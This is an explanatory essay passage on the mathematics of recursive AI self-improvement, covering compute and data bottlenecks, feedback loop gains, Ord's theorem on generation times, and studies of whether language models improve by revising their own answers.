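In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a company's compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as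 before. If it is below 1, they are complements, and adding AI researchers eventually achieves almost nothing. An explosion would then require β to be negative, in which case human researchers could have produced one by themselves.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58 when they counted raw compute. Chips had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies had responded by using far more compute per employee. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead counted experiments close to the size of each company's largest models. These models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips were getting cheaper. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

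Which estimate is better depends on whether experiments of a fixed size remain informative as the largest models grow. If they do, raw compute is the right thing to count. If experiments have to grow with the models, the second estimate is closer to the truth.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but such a large disagreement gives little reason to think anyone knows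 that it did. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reasonably describes the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck as mixed. AI could also make compute less of a bottleneck. If AI systems became better than human researchers at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones, each chip would yield more useful experiments.

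### Chips to run the AI researchers

AI systems that do research run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments. Better inference algorithms reduce the number of chips these systems need, so Cunningham and colleagues add inference efficiency as a second kind of efficiency with its own loop. A more capable AI finds ways to run AI models with less compute, which lets the company put more AI labour into research on training. This loop adds to the main one, so the two together could pass the threshold when the main loop alone falls short.

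Extra AI labour only helps if it keeps finding improvements. In July 2026, Tom Cunningham and three co-workers at METR compared people with AI agents at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' curve of speedup against spending comes from a single run on one task, and later models might get further before stalling. Still, the comparison shows why the cost of AI labour and its usefulness need to be measured separately.

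### Data

A shortage of data may also be a bottleneck, because better algorithms may not make up for it. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. One study found that most algorithmic progress let models learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less likely. But the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

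If Millidge is right, the strength of the loop depends on whether AI can produce the data. It seems a company can benefit only once from filtering bad text out of a training set. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, are more promising because AI could help design new ones.

### Training compute, and algorithms that need scale

A less obvious weakness in the link from efficiency to capability is that an algorithm that halves the compute needed for a small model may not halve it for a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the usual assumption that the proportional savings are the same at both sizes, and found that it fails for the most important advances.

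An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular innovations from that period and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

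They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gave the transformer a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data multiplied the gain by another 3.7. With smaller gains included, the total was about 3,360-fold, much closer to the earlier estimate.

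The large figures are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend would change them a lot. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data, and the history they cover ends in 2023. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported, because they observed it directly.

It also makes algorithmic progress hard to define. The same series of ever larger models can appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, and nothing when compared with ordinary transformers. A forecaster who puts the 63% into an equation for self-improvement may be counting growth in training budgets as algorithmic progress.

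Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme formula:

Q = min(A, T) × T

Here *T* is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. If *T* is fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* from 10 to 100 adds nothing. The elasticity *c* drops from 1 to 0 once *A* passes 10, and the loop stays broken until the company buys more chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a shortage of compute could also make such algorithms hard to discover, because their advantages may look small in small experiments.

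A good reply is that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected budgets to keep growing. AI researchers with a fixed budget would have good reason to look for algorithms that use it better. We can't tell from the historical record whether they would find them, because no leading company had a fixed budget during those years.

METR doesn't consider the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and concludes that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. But the loop depends on all of these inputs, so a single tight bottleneck can be enough to weaken it. Even if each bottleneck is unlikely to bind, there may be a good chance that at least one will. To use invented numbers, if five bottlenecks each had an independent 20% chance of binding, the chance that at least one did would be 67%.

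### Growth spurts

AI will probably speed up some parts of AI development much more than others. Suppose training a model requires two processes and their computing costs add together. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency *A* is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Let AI improve only the second process, while A₁ stays at 1:

| A₂ | A | Increase in A from a further 1% increase in A₂ |
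| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

The first tenfold improvement raises overall efficiency by 82%. A second tenfold improvement raises it by 9%, and any further improvement could add at most about 1%, because nearly all the expense is then in the first process. The loop gain could be above 1 early on, and a company that extrapolated from those months would expect the acceleration to continue when it was about to end.

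Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If the programs running on a company's chips use 50% of the chips' capacity, perfecting those programs can at most double the amount of computation the chips do.

Which parts of AI development agents improve first depends largely on how much time and money it takes to test ideas. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, expect agents to do well at improving prompts and scaffolds, where a trial is quick. They expect agents to do less well at pre-training, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text, because testing whether a change works at full scale takes a lot of time and money. A burst of progress would end when agents had used up the improvements that take little time and money, unless they had become good enough by then to start on the ones that take more.

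### Accelerating at AI research and little else

The loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues split capability into a narrow part, which improves algorithms, and a broad part, which is useful in the rest of the economy. In their model, broad capability doesn't affect whether algorithmic progress accelerates. An AI could keep getting better at optimizing training code, with each gain speeding up the next, while remaining mediocre at running a business.

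Whether broad capability also accelerates depends on how much each algorithmic gain improves it. Suppose *r* is 1.2, so algorithms are accelerating, but each 1% rise in efficiency reduces the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency by 0.3%. The total for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, broad capability would keep improving, but its percentage growth rate would gradually fall while algorithmic progress sped up.

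Acceleration could stay narrow if better algorithms were enough for tasks that a program can check, such as coding and mathematics, while messier work needed data that nobody had collected. But a system that is good only at AI research might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which would remove much of the need for the missing data. Narrow acceleration is therefore little reason for complacency, even if it doesn't by itself imply rapid change elsewhere.

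### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, starts from a different question. If an AI gets slightly better at research, will that gain lead to a larger gain in the next development cycle or a smaller one? The answer depends on a reproduction number, much like the number that epidemiologists use for how many new infections each case causes:

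R = χa/σ

The *recursive gain*, *a*, is how much a small rise in AI research capability would increase later research productivity if none of the benefit were lost. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that benefit that survives testing, integration, training and deployment. The quantity σ is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle when *R* is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

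If *a* is 3, σ is 2 and half the benefit survives, *R* is 0.75. If the company gets better at reviewing and using what its AI produces, so that 80% survives, *R* rises to 1.2 and crosses the threshold with the same model. χ can be high even when people are involved, provided they don't delay or discard too much useful work.

Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. If that scale is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, σ corresponds to β and χa to λ × m × c, so *R* is the loop gain in different symbols. Burtsev also explicitly represents losses inside the company, which are otherwise hidden in the elasticities.

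In Burtsev's basic model, the baseline pace of research works like *k* in the power law. Hiring people or buying chips makes improvements arrive faster but also uses up the easy ones faster, so *R* stays the same. Fast progress is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for *R* to be above 1. A rich company could progress very quickly with *R* at 0.8, while a small laboratory with *R* at 1.2 might start so slowly that its acceleration went unnoticed for several cycles, especially if each cycle was long.

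Feedback can also matter a great deal when *R* stays below 1. In one such simulation by Burtsev, feedback causes AI to pass a high capability threshold in year 74 instead of year 96. The parameters are illustrative and the dates aren't forecasts, but the simulation shows that even though the effect of each small gain fades when *R* is below 1, these effects can still add up to decades.

Like *r*, *R* can fall back below 1, because σ rises steeply near the effective limit of a research approach and outweighs any finite gain. A new approach would move the limit further away and could start another period of amplification.

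### Loops that run through several laboratories

Companies learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's models. An improvement at one company can therefore help another make a discovery that the first can then use.

Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also passes on 0.4 of any gain to the other. One unit of improvement at the first laboratory leads to 0.7 units there in the next round and 0.4 at the second, a total of 1.1. In the round after that, the first laboratory gains 0.65 (0.7 × 0.7 from itself and 0.4 × 0.4 from the other) and the second gains 0.56, a total of 1.21. The total gain keeps growing by 10% a round, although it would die away if either laboratory worked alone.

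For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these values in a table, or matrix, with one row for each laboratory that receives gains and one column for each that supplies them. If the gains pass through the matrix repeatedly, they settle into a pattern that grows or shrinks by a constant factor each round. That factor is the matrix's largest *eigenvalue*. The group amplifies improvements when this eigenvalue is above 1. For the two laboratories, it is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

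The gains have to travel in both directions. If the second laboratory copies the first but gives nothing back, the largest eigenvalue is still only 0.7, because copying helps the second laboratory catch up but doesn't create a new loop. The sum also assumes that what each laboratory receives is new to it. If competitors often make the same discoveries independently, the effective transfer is smaller than the amount of copying suggests.

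In Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, an open group of laboratories with weak internal feedback takes 2.8 years to get from the lower of two capability thresholds to the higher, while closed laboratories with stronger internal feedback take 6.1 years. No one has measured the transfers between real companies. If they are large, a regulator that examined each company separately could find all of them below the threshold and miss an acceleration in the industry.

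### Loops that run through the economy

The conditions so far treat chips as an outside input. Over a longer period, the chip supply is partly a product of AI, because more capable models earn more money, which their developers spend on chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with the technological loops between fields of research, such as software and hardware.

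Their condition for faster-than-exponential growth uses the same mathematics as the group of laboratories. Algorithms, chips and data each have a row and a column in the matrix. Each entry is an elasticity, the percentage by which the growth of one accumulating quantity rises when another quantity rises by 1%. Growth becomes faster than exponential when the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, which can happen even if each quantity's effect on its own growth is below 1.

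Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI companies. If spending on chips and data rises in proportion to output, the condition is that three parts must add up to more than 1. The first is the loop gain from before. The second comes from the loop in which capability raises output, which pays for more training compute and data, which in turn raise capability. The third comes from the loop in which the added output pays for more experiments and AI researchers, which improve algorithms.

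The loop gain in the earlier example was 0.75. Suppose a 1% rise in capability increases output by 0.3%, and a 1% increase in both training compute and data raises capability by 0.75%. The loop through training and data then contributes 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. If a 1% increase in research chips also raises the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.4%, the last loop, which runs through those chips, contributes (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4) / β = 0.15. Adding both contributions to the original 0.75 gives 1.125, so a system that would have slowed down with a fixed number of chips now accelerates.

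"Output" can mean one company's revenue or the output of a whole economy. The company loop already operates, but investors fund much of AI companies' spending because they expect future revenue, so budgets can grow ahead of revenue or collapse before it arrives. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, together with 5% automation of other fields, leads to a singularity within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough, a condition that also appears in Tadepalli's model.

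Economic loops are slower than loops made only of software, because they require building factories, power stations and data centres. They are also easier for outsiders to interrupt. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

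## How the time taken by each round limits the speed of improvement

A better way to train models doesn't speed up a company's research until the company has trained a model that way, tested it and put it to work on research. The power law dA/dt = kA^r leaves out this delay, because in it every gain in *A* speeds up progress immediately. Real loops run in rounds, and the time each full round takes is the *generation time*. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, where it can mean the average age of parents when their children are born.

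Ignoring the wait between rounds causes little error when rounds are short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from its speaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross that distance, so the howl builds up in steps of that length, and a smooth curve describes it well enough for most purposes. Steps in AI development can last months or years, so a forecast covering a few years may include only a handful of them.

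### Rounds of fixed length

Suppose capability starts at 1 and its rate of improvement is *A*², so *r* is 2. In the continuous equation, *A* reaches infinity at time 1. Now suppose improvement comes in rounds that each take one unit of time and add *A*² to *A*:

| Rounds completed | A |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 42 |
| 4 | 1,806 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 |

When the continuous version reaches infinity, this one has only reached 2. After ten rounds *A* has more than 200 digits, but it is still finite. Larger gains wouldn't change that, because by any given date the system has completed a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds vary in length, as long as none is shorter than some fixed minimum.

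The difference comes from compounding. At 100% annual interest, money doubles in a year if the bank pays interest once at the end, and grows to 2.72 times its original amount if the bank pays continuously. That difference is modest, but when growth is faster than exponential, continuous compounding can turn a finite result into an infinite one.

Forecasters often quote doubling times, which combine the length of a round with the size of its gain. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. In the table, the doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at 1. A shrinking doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach a singularity.

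### Ord's theorem

Faster AI researchers might finish each round sooner. Let *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the amounts they add to *A*. In August 2026, Ord proved that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

The proof takes three steps:

1. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is finite on that date.
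2. If the gains add up to a finite total, *A* can never exceed its starting value plus that total, even after infinitely many rounds. A singularity therefore requires both conditions.
3. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and their gains carry *A* past every finite level by the end of it.

An endless series of rounds can fit into a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but the first thousand take about 7.5 years, the first million take about 14.4, and the total has no limit.

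Ord illustrates the theorem with two examples. In the first, the *n*th round takes 1/n years and multiplies *A* by 2^A. If *A* starts at 1, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with 620 digits, all in little more than two years. There is still no singularity, because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity. In the second, the *n*th round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to *A*. This process does have a singularity, because its infinitely many rounds take only about 100.6 years in total, while its gains, though ever smaller, add up to infinity.

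The second process would seem very slow to anyone living through it. It gains about 14 in its first million rounds. One day before the singularity it has gained only about 1,050, a level that the process without a singularity passes in its third round. Getting that far takes a number of rounds with more than 450 digits, which is more than any physical system could complete. Whether a process has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it is over any range that matters to people.

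### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models what would happen to the price of computing once AI could do the work of computer scientists. At the time, the price halved roughly every four years. An AI research community as large as the human one would cut that to two years, and the same money would then buy still more AI researchers. In Solomonoff's equations, the size of this community becomes infinite in under five years if each year's spending would buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists at the starting price. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21. Solomonoff warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations no longer apply.

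Ord gives a simpler version in which each doubling of chip speed halves the time to the next, much like Yudkowsky's case of designers who run on the chips they are improving. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1, the third 0.5, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 4 years. Every round doubles the speed, so the acceleration comes entirely from shorter rounds.

Now suppose that a new generation of chips can't take less than three months, however fast the researchers think. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years as before, but every later one also takes 0.25:

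| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

With the minimum round time, growth becomes exponential, at a factor of 16 a year. The two columns are identical until year 3.75, so an observer couldn't tell from the speeds up to then which path the system was on, even with perfect data.

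In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec found that progress is exponential if computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, but has a singularity if computing power grows as the square of knowledge. In terms of rounds, if the first round takes a year and the *n*th generation is *n* times as fast as the first generation, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and their total has no limit. If the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast, the rounds take 1, 1/4, 1/9 years and so on, and end after about 1.64 years.

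*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) narrowed the gap between speed-ups that fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time and those that don't. Translated into rounds, its result is that a speed-up of *n* log *n* by round *n* isn't enough, but raising the log *n* factor to any power above 1 is. The two cases are so close that rough measurements of shrinking round times could easily misclassify a system.

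### Larger rounds instead of shorter ones

Growth became exponential in the chip example because every round still doubled chip speed. Researchers who can't shorten the rounds might achieve more in each one, and then growth can stay faster than exponential.

Burtsev derives a limit on this kind of acceleration. Suppose a company whose reproduction number *R* is above 1 makes a small unexpected gain in capability, and let τ be the delay before such a gain returns as more productive research. The growth rate of this disturbance, *s*, then satisfies

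e^(sτ) × (1 + s/(vσ)) = R

Here *v* is the speed at which capability is already growing, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When *s* is positive, the second factor is greater than 1, so e^(sτ) must be less than *R*. Taking logarithms gives

s < ln(R)/τ

If *R* is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the disturbance can double every six months at best. If *R* is 1.2, the best possible doubling time is about 23 months. Hiring researchers or buying chips raises *v*, which brings the growth rate closer to the limit set by *R* and the cycle time but never past it. Halving the cycle time would halve either doubling time. To get the same effect through stronger feedback, the company would have to square *R*, for example by raising it from 2 to 4.

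This limit still allows extraordinary growth, because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, derive a matching formula for capability as a whole. In their model, the amount of AI labour depends on capability at an earlier time, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on current capability. With their illustrative numbers, including a return to research of 1.386, capability becomes infinite in under 17 months if there is no delay. Any fixed delay removes this singularity. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, capability would rise from a thousand to a million in about 6.4 months and reach a trillion after another 6.4.

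Li and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't apply if some feedback returns instantly. More efficient inference comes fairly close to this, since a company can use it without training a new model. But it still takes time to test and install, and it would have to keep producing gains on its own to avoid being limited by the slower loop.

### What sets the minimum

The loops in AI development differ enormously in length. Redesigning a scaffold can take seconds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought in March 2025, estimates that training a leading model takes about three months and that fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, takes much less. Putting a better chip design into production takes many months, because factories have to adopt the new technology and then produce a stock of chips. Building a new chip factory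 takes years. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the circuits on the most advanced chips, would take decades.

Ord thinks an agent repeatedly redesigning its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements if the model inside never changed. Such a loop could have a very short generation time and still fail the theorem's other condition, because its gains would add up to a finite total. Forethought expects developers to work on the fastest loops first and move to slower ones as the gains run out. That would raise the typical generation time, whereas a singularity requires it to keep falling.

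Training runs can get shorter as training becomes more efficient. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought estimates that if retraining took no time, software efficiency would have to double about five times for the pace of software progress to double. With retraining, it would have to double about six times, because one doubling would go into shortening training runs. On this estimate, retraining slows the acceleration somewhat but doesn't stop it.

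Retraining causes a longer delay if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simulations, software efficiency reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes 10 months if the first training run lasted 30 days, and 16 months if it lasted 100 days. Software efficiency still reaches infinity in these simulations because they treat retraining as a continuous process with no minimum duration. They are useful for estimating the delay, but they can't show that a singularity would still occur if retraining had a minimum duration.

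Buying more chips doesn't necessarily shorten a round. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that training runs and experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones to finish. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but to shorten each one it needs better technology, such as faster chips. Evaluation can have the same problem, because a company may have to wait while a model does a long research project to find out whether it can.

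Trammell compares this to a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, might let them do more of this work at once. The minimum time can therefore fall as technology improves, even if it never reaches zero.

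The same constraint limits how much a larger workforce can achieve in each round, because AI researchers have to divide up the work and combine their results. Trammell finds that if a company's ability to organise them improves too slowly, automation could raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly the ability to organise AI researchers improves. He suggests giving groups of AI agents of different sizes the same problem for a fixed time and measuring how much further the larger groups get.

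### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord concludes that generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, so if growth becomes faster than exponential, it will probably not lead to a singularity. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist best known for predicting a technological "singularity", also doubted that a mathematical singularity would occur. Ord quotes him asking how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

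Ord finds it plausible that progress would start as exponential at a human pace, accelerate as AI shortened the rounds, and become exponential again at a much faster pace once the rounds couldn't get any shorter. Progress would eventually level off, but the dangerous part could be over before that began.

If capability grows by 10% in the first month and the monthly growth rate then rises by ten percentage points each month, capability is about 310 times its starting level after a year, but it never becomes infinite. A regulator who waited for evidence of a singularity would miss this growth. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Those figures would show how much further the companies could shorten their rounds.

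According to a summary of Ord's July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. His theorem rules out infinite capability under certain conditions, but it doesn't establish that prediction because it leaves open how much capability might grow in a year.

Solomonoff also thought that a finite increase would be enough to overwhelm people. He expected the scientific community, including AIs, to grow to at least 100 times its size during the 11 years his equations took to reach infinity. To convey the effect, he listed a century of developments, including relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in one year.

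## A frozen model working on its own answers

The smallest feedback loop fits inside a single session. A model drafts an answer, critiques it, and then revises it with the question, draft and critique in its context. The revision becomes the next draft. Each round takes seconds or minutes, so generation time hardly limits this loop.

Only the text changes from round to round. The same weights produce both the mistake and the critique, so a model that treats a false theorem as true will probably approve a proof that relies on it. Revision can still help because the model now has a draft as well as the question. The draft may contain a useful intermediate result, or an arithmetic slip that is easier to spot afterward than to avoid while writing.

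### Three sources of improvement

A model's second answer may be better than its first for three reasons. One is extra computation, since a model does a roughly fixed amount for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and writing more gives it more computation to work out the answer. Another is new information from outside, such as a compiler's error message, a failed test or a search result. The third is the model's own judgment about which parts of the draft are wrong. Only the third is self-criticism in the usual sense, but it can easily get credit for gains from the other two.

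In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that partly separates them. They had small open models write eight solutions to each maths problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then vote on the answer. On 500 problems, the smallest model scored 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. When they removed the critique and kept the rewriting, it still scored 55.6%, so about nine-tenths of the gain didn't depend on an explicit critique.

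In 2023, Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model gives itself feedback and revises its answer. The same year, Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, add that Self-Refine's gains level off within a few rounds.

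Later models had similar trouble on hard, open-ended questions. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems in subjects from law to mathematics and let them revise up to four times. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten. Without feedback, the pass rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1%, and no model gained more than 2.6 points. When the researchers told the models which items they had failed, GPT-5 reached 79.0%, and Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

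Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it could see the full checklist while revising, and 31.3% when it couldn't. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix a problem but struggle to find it. That is probably part of the explanation, but the checklist also describes what a good answer includes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the model's judgment.

### Corrected answers and spoiled ones

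Revision can turn wrong answers into right ones and right answers into wrong ones. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, and suppose each round corrects a share *c* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The new accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c

Accuracy stops changing when the number of spoiled answers equals the number of corrected ones, so that as = (1 − a)c. Solving for *a* gives the level that accuracy tends towards:

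a* = c/(c + s)

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive this result along with the path to it. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from a* by 1 − c − s. With *c* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.05, accuracy tends to 80% and the distance shrinks by a quarter each round:

| Revisions | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
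| 0 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 82.4% |
| 10 | 78.3% | 80.6% |

The same model, revising with the same skill, improves one set of answers and makes the other worse. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) explains that this matters most for models that are already accurate, because they have many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to correct. If a model is right 95% of the time and spoils 2% of its right answers, it has to correct 38% of its wrong ones to keep its accuracy from falling.

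Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, none newer than 2024, over five rounds of revision. They estimated *c* and *s* from one round, and the resulting curves closely matched the observed accuracy in all five. The final accuracy did not change when they changed the starting accuracy.

The formula is also encouraging for hard problems because, as *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) points out, most answers end up right whenever *c* is larger than *s*, even if both are tiny. With *c* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.01, accuracy approaches 67%, but takes about 23 rounds to get halfway there from its starting point.

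Sometimes a model that revises its answer is only answering the question again. A model that ignored its draft and started afresh would correct some answers and get others wrong, so its average accuracy would stay the same. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) used this as their baseline in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. They ran five models ten times each under two conditions, revising their own answers and answering again without seeing them. On a multiple-choice maths task, none of the five gained significantly from revising, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost two points. In a smaller test, the newer GPT-5.2 scored 84.2% on its first answers and 83.1% after revising them.

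Tao and colleagues report no significant gain on questions about the order of events either, but their table contains one, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising from 53.0% to 54.8%. All five models got worse at rating film reviews. A more neutral prompt reduced that decline, so part of it came from the original prompt, which asked the models to agree or disagree with the earlier rating.

The researchers then told each model whether its answer to the maths task was right, without revealing the correct option. GPT-4o scored 86.5% with this signal and 79.1% without it. All five models kept at least 97% of their right answers, so the signal brought *s* close to zero. Its effect on *c* was weaker. Random guessing among the three remaining options would correct a third of the wrong answers, and GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, DeepSeek-R1 41.3% and Llama 3.1 405B 16.8%.

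If *s* is zero, accuracy approaches 100% for any positive *c*. But a program that knew no mathematics could get every four-option question right within four tries, by crossing off each option it learned was wrong. In a loop with a reliable outside check, much of the improvement may come from the check.

Tao and colleagues argue that the failures occur because rereading a draft gives a model no new information about the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people in their study also had nothing new to read, and their average accuracy on the maths task rose from 83% to 88%. By the same argument, working through a sum on paper would never help, since the question already determines everything in the working. A second look can help by using information that the first attempt left unused. Information theory doesn't rule this out, though these models rarely managed it with this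 prompt.

The share of right answers that a model abandons also depends heavily on what it reads before it revises. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models read an argument against answers they had got right and abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of them, depending on the model. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave up 20% of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?", but there were only 20 such answers. Both tests put more pressure on the model than an ordinary request to revise, but a scaffold whose critic always objects would put similar pressure on every draft.

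The two shares can also change between revisions, so predicting a later revision from the first can badly underestimate the damage. In *RefineBench*, DeepSeek-R1's first revision spoiled about 6% of the checklist items that were right and corrected 3% of those that were wrong. Its second spoiled 43% and corrected 14%.

### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they give a final answer, do much of their revising within a single response. They try an approach, detect a problem and try another. This helps up to a point. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The model scored 25.0% with no working and 58.3% with its usual amount.

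They also interrupted the model's reasoning after each step and made it answer immediately. On a third of the AIME problems, Qwen3 had the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one. Stopping at the first right answer every time would have raised its score to 91.7%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 22% of its attempts went from right to wrong.

These figures probably overstate how often a model solves a problem and then abandons the solution, because they include lucky guesses. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) finds about three short-lived changes of answer in a typical piece of reasoning, so on a multiple-choice test a model will sometimes briefly pick the right option by chance. Luck is a less likely explanation on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, but its 30 questions are a small sample.

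Stopping a model at its first right answer requires knowing the right answer. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that doesn't require this on models that reason about images. They ended the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five steps. This cut the length by about half but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, so some of the later steps had been useful.

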